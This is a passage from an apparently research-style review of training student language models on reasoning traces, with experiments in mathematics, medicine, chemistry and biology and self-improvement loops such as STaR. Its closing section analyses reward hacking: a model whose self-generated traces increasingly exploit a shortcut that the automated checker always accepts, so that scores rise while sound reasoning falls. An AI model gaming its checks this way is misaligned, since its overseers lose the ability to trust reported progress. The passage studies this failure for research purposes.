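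The model mastered the question format and the known facts in one or two passes. It learned the unknown facts more slowly but eventually learned about 95% of them. Meanwhile, its accuracy on other facts it had known before training fell by about 15 points from its peak. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, this drop did not occur.

They also tried training only some of the model's parts. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly at the end of training.

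| Parts trained | Known facts in training | New facts | Known facts not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0 | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 99.7 | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 94.6 | 1.0 | 93.1 |

Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they trained only the attention layers, the model learned how to do the task but almost none of the new facts. This is the clearest evidence that elicitation and knowledge acquisition are separate processes, at least for short factual answers. They did not test reasoning traces.

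The loss of old facts depends on what the new ones resemble. After the model was trained on a million new facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", its score on facts about real cities fell by 39 points. When the places had random codes for names, the loss never exceeded 4 points. A training penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model prevented most of the loss, cutting it from the original 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also helps.

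A small set of traces is limited more by how few facts it covers than by forgetting. The 8,000 facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment were unrelated, so learning one was unlikely to help with another, and each needed its own training example. A thousand traces that each use five facts cover at most 5,000, many of which the student will already know.

Repeating the same traces does not solve this. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes models that learn to match search queries to web addresses. A 0.6-billion-parameter model stored 3.6 times as much when it saw each pair 16 times instead of twice, and it then recalled its training pairs slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter model that had seen each pair twice. Repeating the same queries did not help it match new queries to the same pages, but training on more varied queries did. Repeating a thousand traces a hundred times might likewise fix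 their facts in the student's memory without making it much better at using those facts to answer new questions.

### A toy calculation of the ceiling

A simple calculation shows how missing facts limit what better reasoning can achieve. It is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that a question requires m independent facts, that the student knows each with probability q, and that it reasons correctly with probability r when it has them all. Its expected score is

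$$\text{score} = r \times q^m$$

Traces that only elicit existing ability can raise r to at most 1, so the ceiling is q^m. With five facts and q = 0.9, that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The last column below adds lucky guesses on a four-option test.

| Chance of knowing each fact | Ceiling with open answers | Ceiling with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 69% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 93% |

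The ceiling also affects how good a set of traces appears to be. If the traces raise r from 0.4 to 0.9, a student with q = 0.9 improves from 24% to 53% on open questions, while one with q = 0.7 improves only from 7% to 15%. A disappointing result on a science test therefore doesn't prove that the traces were poor.

The ceiling is higher on real questions because knowledge comes in clusters, so a student that can recall four of the facts can probably recall the fifth. In the extreme case, where it can recall either all five or none, the ceiling at q = 0.9 is 90%. A student can also derive some facts from others or rule out wrong options. Kaplan and colleagues cite evidence that models contain facts they fail to produce when prompted directly, and that reasoning sometimes helps them recall these facts. Long traces could then raise q as well as r, without teaching any facts. Calculating the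 ceiling for a real test would require measuring what the student can recall when it is allowed to reason.

### What this predicts for mathematics, science and practical skill

Competition mathematics relies on a fairly small body of facts, which pretraining covers many times over. If the hypothesis is right, gains should come early and then slow as traces are added, different sets of good traces should work about equally well, and student models with little mathematics in their pretraining should gain little. The results so far mostly fit these predictions. The main exception is that performance on hard problems keeps improving steadily with more traces, which suggests that students need more traces to learn to carry out long solutions reliably than to start reasoning.

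In factual science, the first few hundred or thousand traces should bring a smaller jump, up to a ceiling set by the student's existing knowledge. After that, more traces should help only if they contain facts that the test requires and the student lacks. A larger student, or one that can look things up, should have a higher ceiling. GPQA scores for 32-billion-parameter students hardly change between a thousand traces and a million, which looks like such a ceiling. The small Llama student in *NaturalThoughts* was still improving at 500,000 traces. It may have been learning facts, learning to reason more reliably, or both. Experiments in medicine and chemistry can help separate these explanations if they test recall as well as reasoning. It would be strong evidence against this account if a thousand traces raised scores on questions that require facts missing from both the student and the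 traces.

Practical skills also require reliability over many steps and knowledge of procedures. Errors build up in a long task, as they do in a long solution, unless the model can notice and repair them, and traces with a single question and answer give it little practice at that. Some procedures are learned by doing, and people seldom write them down. A few traces should therefore help most in work such as programming, where pretraining includes a great deal of written material and a model can run its attempts and see what went wrong. They should help least in hands-on work, where the student and teacher models may both lack much of the necessary knowledge.

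Similarly, if developers removed a hazardous subject from a model's pretraining data, the model has little knowledge of that subject for traces to elicit. Teaching it the subject should therefore take far more data than teaching it to reason about something it already knows.

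## Experiments in medicine, biology and chemistry

If reasoning traces mainly bring out knowledge the student model already has, they should help less in fields where one missing fact can make an answer wrong. Medicine is the best field for testing this, because public exams supply hundreds of thousands of questions with answer keys, and several teams have trained similar small models on them. Chemistry and biology allow fewer comparisons, because most reasoning models in those fields combine training on traces with other kinds of training.

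The medical studies share three main tests. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA gives the abstract of a research paper and asks a yes, no or maybe question about it. All three have separate training questions, and the teams drew most of their traces from these.

### A thousand medical traces against 23,000

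Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, repeated the s1 experiment with medical questions. They started with about 196,000 questions and dropped every one that a 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer, which left 37,816. R1 wrote a trace for each and got 62% right. Removing duplicates and overlaps with the tests left 23,493 correct traces. The team drew 1,000 of these, spread over medical specialties and source exams. They trained Qwen students with the same settings as s1. The scores below are averages over ten sets of medical questions.

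| Student | Untrained | Untrained, told to think step by step | 1,000 traces | 23,493 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.3 | 53.4 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.2 | not tested |

The smaller student gained 6.5 points from the first thousand traces and only 2.6 from the other 22,000, the latter equal to about 1.9 points per tenfold increase in traces. Without any training, an instruction to think step by step added two points, about a third of the first gain. On the medical part of GPQA, that instruction raised the 7-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 52.6%, slightly more than the 51.8% scored by the version trained on a thousand traces.

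The gains extended to tests that do not share a source with the training questions. With a thousand traces, the smaller student improved by an average of 5.8 points on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and by 6.8 points on the other seven sets.

Student size mattered more than the number of traces. The 7-billion-parameter student needed all 23,493 traces to match the 32-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained on any. Training the larger model on a thousand traces then put it eight points ahead.

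Careful selection made little difference. In a separate comparison, the smaller student averaged 54.8% after training on a thousand random traces and 56.6% after training on the selected thousand. The same selected set gave 57.8% in the main results, so scores for the same training data vary by more than a percentage point. The selected set also contained more than four times as many MedQA questions as the random one, and MedQA was among the tests that improved most.

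### Longer thinking and missing facts

Huang and colleagues varied the number of tokens their student models could use per question. Accuracy rose with the limit up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell. Budget forcing had helped s1 in mathematics by making it continue its trace, but in medicine it gave almost no improvement and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

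In one MedQA question, a girl's kidneys are fused at their lower ends, and the student must name the artery that stops them from rising to their normal position. The student first gave the correct artery, but when forced to continue, it made a false claim about the anatomy and changed its answer. Another question required knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, branches from the internal carotid system. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on a thousand traces lacked this fact and answered wrongly, despite writing the longest trace of the three students. The same model trained on 23,493 traces and the 32-billion-parameter student both had the fact and answered correctly after much shorter reasoning.

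Huang and colleagues conclude that missing medical knowledge is the bottleneck. Their case studies illustrate this but are too few to show how common the problem is. The stronger evidence is that extra thinking stopped raising scores so early, while using a larger student model raised nearly all of them.

### How much the reasoning itself contributes

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, built medical reasoning traces before R1 was available. They used GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning traces by default. They turned 40,000 difficult exam questions into open questions with a single correct answer. GPT-4o attempted each question, and a second GPT-4o prompt compared the result with the answer key. If the answer was wrong, the program picked one of four instructions at random: try a new approach, return to an earlier step,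 check the reasoning or correct it. Once an answer passed, GPT-4o rewrote all the attempts, including the wrong ones, as one continuous trace.

Checking answers was harder than in mathematics because medical terms have many synonyms. In a sample of 200 judgments, simple text matching was right 70.5% to 74.5% of the time, compared with about 95% for GPT-4o.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 of these traces and then applied reinforcement learning on another 20,000 problems. The model's average score over seven groups of medical and biological questions rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after training on the traces and to 63.9% after reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 70.3% to 71.0% and then to 73.4%. The traces alone hardly helped the larger model, possibly because GPT-4o's traces contained little that a model of that size had not already learned.

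Chen and colleagues also trained the smaller student on other versions of the data. The figures below average their results over five tests.

| Training material | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | not tested |
| Correct option only | 58.2 | not tested |
| Final written response, no trace | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| Short trace | 61.0 | 63.6 |
| Long trace with wrong turns | 63.0 | 66.6 |

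More than half of the 4.6-point gain from fine-tuning came from written responses without reasoning traces. The long traces added less than two points at that stage but made the later reinforcement learning more effective.

Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025) found a similar margin in a much larger project, *ReasonMed*. Three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters each wrote three solutions to each of about 195,000 questions, producing 1.75 million in total. The team selected and repaired 370,000 of these and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. The student scored 69.1% overall when trained on the full reasoning, 67.0% when trained on short summaries of it, and 69.6% when trained on both.

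### Whether more traces teach more medicine

ReasonMed has 16 times as many traces as the larger m1 set, but their raw scores can't be placed on one learning curve because the same model scores differently in each team's tests. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the finished model of Chen and colleagues, scores 72.6% on MedQA in its developers' tests, 74.8% in those of Huang and colleagues and 65.4% in those of Sun, Qian and colleagues. The table therefore uses that model as a common reference and shows how many points each 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored above or below it.

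| Training-set size | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (m1) | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| 23,493 (m1) | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| 370,000 (ReasonMed) | +1.5 | +4.1 |

The last step brought almost no improvement on MedQA, but on MedMCQA the student kept improving by four to five points per tenfold increase in traces. This may be because 94% of ReasonMed's questions come from MedMCQA's own training set. Those questions cover most of the exam's syllabus, so the student probably learned some of the facts that the exam tests. The comparison is rough, since the two projects used different teachers and slightly different starting models, but it fits the idea that large numbers of traces help when they contain the relevant facts.

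Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, were concerned that GPT-4o makes medical mistakes even when its reasoning is plausible. In one HuatuoGPT-o1 trace, for instance, it wrongly dismisses early steroids as a treatment for acute respiratory distress. To put correct facts into the traces, the team tried using a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the links between them. For each question, a program looked for the shortest chains of links from the details of the case to the correct answer. One chain runs from difficulty walking, through ataxia (poor coordination), to a type of brain tumor. GPT-4o then wrote a trace that followed the relevant chains.

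The team generated about 45,000 traces and kept the 32,682 from which GPT-4o could work out the right answer. They compared these with Chen and colleagues' traces on the same two student models, averaging the results over eight sets of questions.

| Student | Untrained | HuatuoGPT-o1 traces | MedReason traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.8 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.1 | 42.1 | 44.7 |

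Doctors in seven specialties also preferred the MedReason explanations. But the lead of one to three points is weak evidence that the added facts were responsible, because MedReason also had more traces and drew on more sources of questions. On MedQA, both students did better with the HuatuoGPT-o1 traces. Mistral gained nine points on PubMedQA, where the abstract supplies the evidence needed for the answer, so some of its improvement can hardly be new medical knowledge.

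Removing the roughly 12,000 failed traces raised the Llama student's average on six question sets by 1.1 points. Wrong traces also did little harm in mathematics, so they don't seem to be much more harmful in medicine.

### Whether mathematical reasoning carries over to medicine

In *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), researchers from three universities tested whether a student trained mostly on mathematics traces also reasons better about medicine. They gave the same medical training to an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and to DeepSeek's distilled student of that size, using about 40,000 examples from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project.

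The researchers scored the reasoning as well as the answers. GPT-4o split each response into steps, and they calculated two measures. The knowledge index is the share of steps whose factual claims agree with medical textbooks. Information gain measures how much each step helps a separate language model predict the correct answer. That model's uncertainty is expressed as perplexity (PPL), which is high when the model finds the answer surprising, and for a response of t steps

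$$\text{information gain} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(PPL_{i-1} - PPL_i\right)$$

A step can therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a true but irrelevant statement raises the knowledge index without helping to reach the answer.

| Student after medical fine-tuning | Accuracy | Knowledge index | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 63.4 | 2.35 |
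| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 38.1 | 56.5 | 2.25 |

The distilled student was almost 15 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Its reasoning steps were nearly as informative but contained more factual errors, which suggests that it lacked medical knowledge rather than reasoning skill. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap, raising the ordinary student's accuracy to 60.0% and lowering the distilled student's to 31.5%.

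The experiment does not show that distillation caused the difference. The researchers treat the two students as having the same starting point, but DeepSeek's began as a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, which may have lost medical knowledge through that specialization. The medical training also cut examples off at 1,024 tokens, which may have particularly hurt a student trained on long traces.

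The MedReason experiments are a fairer comparison, because DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student comes from a general-purpose Llama model. The student averaged 41.8% over the eight question sets before medical training and 47.4% after, while the ordinary Llama chat model went from 45.8% to 51.2%. Both gained over five points, and the distilled student stayed about four behind. So mathematics traces gave the student no advantage in medicine, but the penalty was much smaller than 15 points.

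These results concern small students. LIMO's 32-billion-parameter student did improve on science questions after training on mathematics alone.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* also helps to separate knowledge from elicitation. Fine-tuning on medical traces raised the ordinary student's knowledge index from 49.7 to 63.4. Reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded correct answers but gave no explanations, raised it to 60.2. Much of the improvement in factual accuracy therefore seems to come from learning to use facts the student already had and to avoid doubtful ones. The researchers describe the same effect in a question about a cancer drug that damages hearing, where the student chose the right drug after reinforcement learning and avoided reasoning from a false claim about how another drug works.

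Information gain fell during fine-tuning, from 0.39 to 0.22 per step in medicine. The formula divides by the number of steps, and the fine-tuned student wrote more of them, some redundant, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the student became worse at reasoning.

Selecting difficult questions lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 49.3% in this study, whereas it had helped slightly in m1. The results probably differ because m1 compared sets of equal size, while selection in this study also left the student with fewer examples.

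### Chemistry

The main chemistry model, ether0, comes from FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues built it from Mistral-Small, a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters, without further pretraining on chemistry texts (*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, 2025). It reads and writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of characters. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. Its tasks include translating a chemical name into a structure, predicting the product of a reaction and altering a molecule to make it more soluble in water.

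The team used traces at two points. First, they had R1 attempt some of the problems. R1 got fewer than 1% right on many tasks, so rejecting wrong answers would have left almost no traces. The team instead kept responses that ended in a valid structure and contained relevant reasoning, then had Mistral-Small shorten them. Fine-tuning on the resulting 14,021 traces taught the student to reason about molecules in words and to answer in the right format. Because R1 was wrong so often, these traces can't have taught the student to solve the hardest tasks.

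The student acquired that ability through reinforcement learning. Narayanan and colleagues trained seven specialist copies on different groups of tasks, with software checking the answers. They collected the specialists' correct responses throughout this training, filtered them for quality and kept at most two per problem. They then fine-tuned a single model on the resulting 186,010 sequences and the first 14,021 traces. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train it on all the tasks, which took four days on 384 graphics processors.

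The second set of traces is closer to ordinary distillation, because the specialists could do what the student was supposed to learn. It averages about 10,000 traces for each of the 18 main kinds of task. That was enough, but fewer might also have worked, because the team did not try to find the minimum.

Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0 outperforms general-purpose models and human experts at designing molecules, and that it needs less data than specialized chemistry models. They count their data as 640,730 problems, but the model makes several attempts at each problem used in reinforcement learning, so it probably generated many more traces than that. Some of its answers are checked using predictive models. For example, a suggested reaction passes if a program predicts that it will yield the target molecule, which doesn't guarantee that it would work in a laboratory.

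DrugReasoner, a model for drug research, also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). Its developers rewarded it for five qualities, including how interpretable its explanations are and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. In chemistry, then, researchers have mostly used traces to prepare a student model for reinforcement learning or to teach it what other models learned that way.

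### Biology and sequence data

A student model can draw on what it learned from textbooks and papers to answer written biology questions. Chen and colleagues' 20,000 medical traces raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score from 33.8% to 41.2% on GPQA's genetics questions and from 46.8% to 53.5% on its molecular biology questions. Reinforcement learning brought the scores to 48.8% and 59.7%. The scores remain uncertain because the tests are so short, even though the team averaged five runs.

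A model trained mainly on ordinary text has seen few DNA, RNA or protein sequences with an explanation of what they do. *Biology-Instructions* (2024) found that even GPT-4 struggled with tasks involving these sequences. The researchers trained their own model in three stages, first on more sequence data, then on a large set of questions and answers covering 21 tasks, and finally on examples with reasoning. This order suggests they expected the model to learn the subject mainly in the first two stages.

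BioReason, a 2025 model, combines a model already trained on DNA with a Qwen3 language model of 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, the DNA model converts a sequence into lists of numbers, which the language model takes as input along with the question. The developers keep the DNA model's parameters fixed, fine-tune the combined system on step-by-step explanations, and then use reinforcement learning. One of the system's tasks is to judge whether a genetic variant is likely to cause disease and to explain the mechanism.

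In this design, the traces teach the language model to connect the DNA model's output with biological concepts and put the connection into words. They don't need to teach it to read DNA from scratch. *Reasoning4Sciences* says that the training also ensures the model understands the underlying biophysics. A convincing explanation doesn't establish this, because a language model might produce one from the question's wording or a gene's name while making little use of the DNA sequence. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) examines this problem.

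*Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026) distinguishes prediction, such as identifying what an enzyme does, from reasoning, which explains how features of the sequence support that prediction. The paper notes that the field has no standard way to generate or evaluate long traces about sequences, and offers a benchmark in which experts help define what a good explanation should contain. Without such a standard, trace counts from different sequence models are hard to compare.

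### Are the gains per trace smaller than in mathematics?

Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison, because a test on which students already score 84% leaves little room for improvement. A fairer unit is the odds of a correct answer, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Doubling the odds takes a student from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. If training raises a score from s₁ to s₂ percent, it multiplies the odds by

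$$\frac{s_2/(100-s_2)}{s_1/(100-s_1)}$$

The table applies this to students before and after training on traces, excluding any later reinforcement learning. The medical scores are averages over each team's own tests.

| Field and project | Traces trained on | Student | Score before → after | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, s1 (AIME 2024) | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 → 50.0 | 23.3 | 2.7 |
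| Mathematics, s1 (MATH-500) | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.0 → 92.6 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Mixed science, s1 (GPQA Diamond) | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.0 → 56.6 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Medicine, m1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 60.7 → 68.2 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Medicine, m1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.3 → 57.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Medicine, m1 | 23,493 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.3 → 60.3 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
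| Medicine, HuatuoGPT-o1 | 20,000 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.4 → 59.8 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Medicine, HuatuoGPT-o1 | 20,000 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.3 → 71.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Medicine, MedReason | 32,682 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.8 → 51.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Medicine, MedReason | 32,682 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.1 → 44.7 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Biology, HuatuoGPT-o1 (molecular biology) | 20,000 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.8 → 53.5 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

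ReasonMed is missing because its main results don't include a score for the untrained student. Ether0 is also missing, because its traces were steps in a longer process that relied on reinforcement learning.

Gains per trace seem to be smaller in medicine. The best evidence comes from comparing s1 with the larger m1 student, which had the same starting model, number of traces and training settings. Medicine gained almost as many points as MATH-500, but the odds of a correct answer rose far more on both mathematics tests than in medicine, where they rose about as much as on GPQA. Multiple-choice tests understate progress somewhat because some answers would be right by guessing, but correcting GPQA for this raises its odds factor only to about 1.5.

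Part of the difference comes from trace length. Most of m1's traces have around 1,000 tokens, while s1's average about 4,700. The medical student model therefore had much less text to learn from, and the gap may be narrower per token than per trace. Longer traces would not necessarily have closed the gap, since Huang and colleagues' student models gained nothing from thinking beyond about 4,000 tokens.

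The number of traces also has a different effect in medicine, where using 23 times as many raised the smaller m1 student's factor only from 1.3 to 1.4. This fits the idea that each new trace supplies only a few useful facts. But none of these teams first established which facts a student lacked and then checked whether the traces had taught them, so the reason for the medical gains is less certain than their size.

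## Growing a small seed of traces by self-generation and filtering

A student model that can already solve some problems can write its own traces. If a program can pick out the good ones, a small seed of teacher traces might grow into a large training set without more requests to the teacher.

### The loop on mathematics problems

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early version of this loop around GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They wrote about ten worked examples and took thousands of school word problems from a collection called GSM8K, which has an answer key. Each round had four steps:

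1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a solution to each training problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with the key and discards the solutions that got them wrong.
3. For each failed problem, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a solution leading to it. The researchers keep the solutions that get there and delete the hint.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the new model writes the next round's solutions.

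Later versions usually begin by fine-tuning on the seed instead of putting it in the prompt. Either way, the loop needs questions and answers but no worked solutions beyond the seed, as *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out.

GPT-J's score on GSM8K rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without the hints and 10.7% with them. Training on final answers alone gave 5.8%. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, the loop raised the score from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training on answers alone gave 60.0%.

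The loop's weakness is that problems the model never solves add nothing to its training. Without hints, the final GSM8K model had trained on solutions to only 25% of the problems, or about 1,900. If each of the 36 rounds covered all 7,473 training problems, the model wrote about 269,000 solutions in total. In a separate test on addition, the model generally made little progress on longer numbers until it had mastered shorter ones. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start the loop even on addition.

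### Later versions

STaR throws away wrong solutions. A successor called V-STaR keeps them to train a second model that judges solutions, and improves accuracy by 4% to 17% on programming and mathematics tests, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

Filtering self-generated traces is closely related to reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues show that keeping only correct solutions approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main practical difference is that reinforcement learning updates the model after every small batch of attempts, so the model always learns from its current behavior.

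On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues described in 2024, also trains the student on its own attempts but brings the teacher back. The teacher assigns a probability to each token in an attempt, which shows where the student went wrong. The teacher writes no traces, but it must process every attempt the student makes. Many such methods need live access to the teacher, which *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) notes is not always available.

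### DeepSeek-R1's cold start

A much larger version of the loop produced the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek-R1's distilled models. It began with R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, which DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone in about 5.3 million attempts (512 at each of 10,400 steps).

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So DeepSeek-AI had it answer thousands of questions several times each, kept the correct and readable traces, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. Human annotators supplied examples for the rewriting and checked the results. These "cold-start" traces became the seed for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the scores, in percent, after each stage.

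| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Base model trained on the cold-start traces | 59.0 | 66.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| Base model retrained on the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| After more reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The base model started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, so a few thousand traces were enough for about 70% of the gain R1-Zero made in all its attempts. But R1-Zero generated those traces, so it had to make the attempts first.

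R1-Zero started with no seed traces, so a model this strong evidently doesn't need them to learn competition mathematics. DeepSeek-AI says it added the cold start mainly to make the product pleasant to use. It also says the base model's pretraining data contained many reasoning traces, so the loop could reinforce much reasoning the model had already learned.

### How a seed changes later reinforcement learning

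A smaller model may lack the habits that reinforcement learning needs. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A program can check any answer, and the game takes hardly any knowledge beyond arithmetic.

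Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models with 3 billion parameters, both started with low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. In its early attempts, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from dead ends more often than Llama did.

They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed these habits, fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched Qwen. Seeds with empty traces or meaningless filler left it at 30% to 35%, so length alone did not help. A seed of only wrong solutions worked as well as one with correct solutions, provided they showed the same habits.

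Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already appears in some successful attempts. The seed made that behavior common enough to be rewarded. The student then generated about 256,000 traces of its own (256 puzzles per step, four attempts at each, over 250 steps), so the teacher supplied fewer than one in 250 of all the traces.

The experiment tested two small models on one game, Countdown, and the seed traces came from the same game. In a second experiment, Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematics text rewritten to show the same habits, so the effect doesn't depend on Countdown examples. But both models could already add and multiply. Countdown needs so little knowledge that it is useful for isolating habits, but researchers can't use it to test whether a seed would work where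 a model lacks the necessary knowledge.

### A model's own traces against a teacher's

Once a student can reason, its own traces might suit it better than a stronger model's. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) claim this in *Hint Tuning*, although their main aim was to make reasoning models write less. They had each model answer the 1,000 s1 questions, then cut its trace to the shortest opening that allowed an ordinary chat model to finish the problem. If no opening was enough, they kept the whole trace. The table compares this method with training on s1.1, which contains R1's full traces for the same questions. Scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

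| Student | Before | 1,000 own traces, shortened | 1,000 traces from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.3 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 40.7 | 40.7 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 14B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B | 51.6 | 50.9 | 57.2 |

Three of the four students scored higher with the teacher's traces. The models' own traces left accuracy about the same and cut response length by roughly 30%, as the researchers wanted.

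The claim rests on a separate test, in which a student trained on its own traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on the HMMT competition. With R1's traces it scored 43.3% and 26.7%. These appear to be single runs on 30 problems. The student seems to be Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, that model's corresponding HMMT scores are 32.7% and 30.8%, so most of the 27-point HMMT lead is probably noise. The student also scored higher on AIME 2025, 73.3%, before either kind of training.

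Fan and colleagues argue that a student must learn the teacher's style as well as the skill when their styles differ. That could explain why R1's traces hurt the Qwen student and helped the DeepSeek student, which had already trained on similar traces. A simpler explanation is that a student that scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, two points below R1, could gain little from R1's traces.

They also report that performance levels off beyond 1,000 samples. With 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 samples, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.0%, 50.0%, 52.5% and 51.6% on AIME 2024. All four scores were below the 53.8% it had scored before, so accuracy did not improve. Output length fell from 16,400 tokens with 200 samples to 9,900 with 1,000 and then stayed there. A thousand samples were enough to teach this model when to stop, but the result doesn't show how many it would need to learn a new skill.

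### Choosing again in every round

Goncharov and colleagues selected traces repeatedly but had a teacher write them. They collected traces from DeepSeek V4 for the training questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. When the teacher was wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked it to revise its reasoning, much as STaR did with hints. Before each of 200 rounds, the student answered every question with a single token. A program then drew 1,024 traces, favoring questions on which the student was much less certain than two models with about 70 billion parameters. The student trained on these traces and on 256 answers without reasoning.

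Three students with 3 to 4 billion parameters averaged 57.2% with this method and 51.6% with plain distillation on a similar budget. Random selection, with the same bare answers mixed in, gave 55.1%. So choosing by uncertainty accounted for only about two of the 5.6 points gained over plain distillation.

Students trained on a selection fixed at the start did much worse, averaging 43.7% with 1,024 traces and 47.2% with 3,072. The comparison is uneven because these runs also lacked the bare answers and used a different selection rule. Still, a fixed thousand traces seems to have been too few for a test that covers so many subjects. The method also saved no teacher traces, because the whole pool had to exist before the first round.

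### Why the loop needs a reliable checker

Mathematics and code suit the loop because a program can compare a number with an answer key or run the code. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to determine. It included biology only as multiple-choice questions, which made up about 31% of its 22,000 science questions.

Multiple choice is a weak check on reasoning. With five options, a random guess passes 20% of the time, and the loop then trains the model on whatever reasoning came before the guess. Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more varied solutions made results worse, because more of them reached the right answer through bad reasoning. In arithmetic, the model's written steps eventually became meaningless.

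An invented example shows how such errors can build up. Suppose 30% of a model's first attempts are sound, 65% contain ordinary mistakes, and 5% use a shortcut that the checker always accepts. The checker also accepts 80% of the sound attempts, rejecting the rest for reasons such as format, and 2% of the attempts with ordinary mistakes. After each round, the model's new attempts have the same mix as the traces it trained on.

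| Round | Sound attempts | Attempts accepted | Shortcuts among accepted traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 17% |
| 2 | 79% | 80% | 21% |
| 3 | 79% | 84% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 85% | 29% |
| 5 | 71% | 86% | 34% |

The first round does a lot of good, since it removes nearly all the ordinary mistakes. From the third round on, the acceptance rate keeps rising while the share of sound attempts falls, and anyone watching only the checker would think the model was still improving. If the checker accepts a fraction c_f of flawed traces of some kind and a fraction c_s of sound ones, the ratio of flawed to sound after r rounds is

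$$\frac{F_r}{S_r} = \frac{F_0}{S_0}\left(\frac{c_f}{c_s}\right)^r$$

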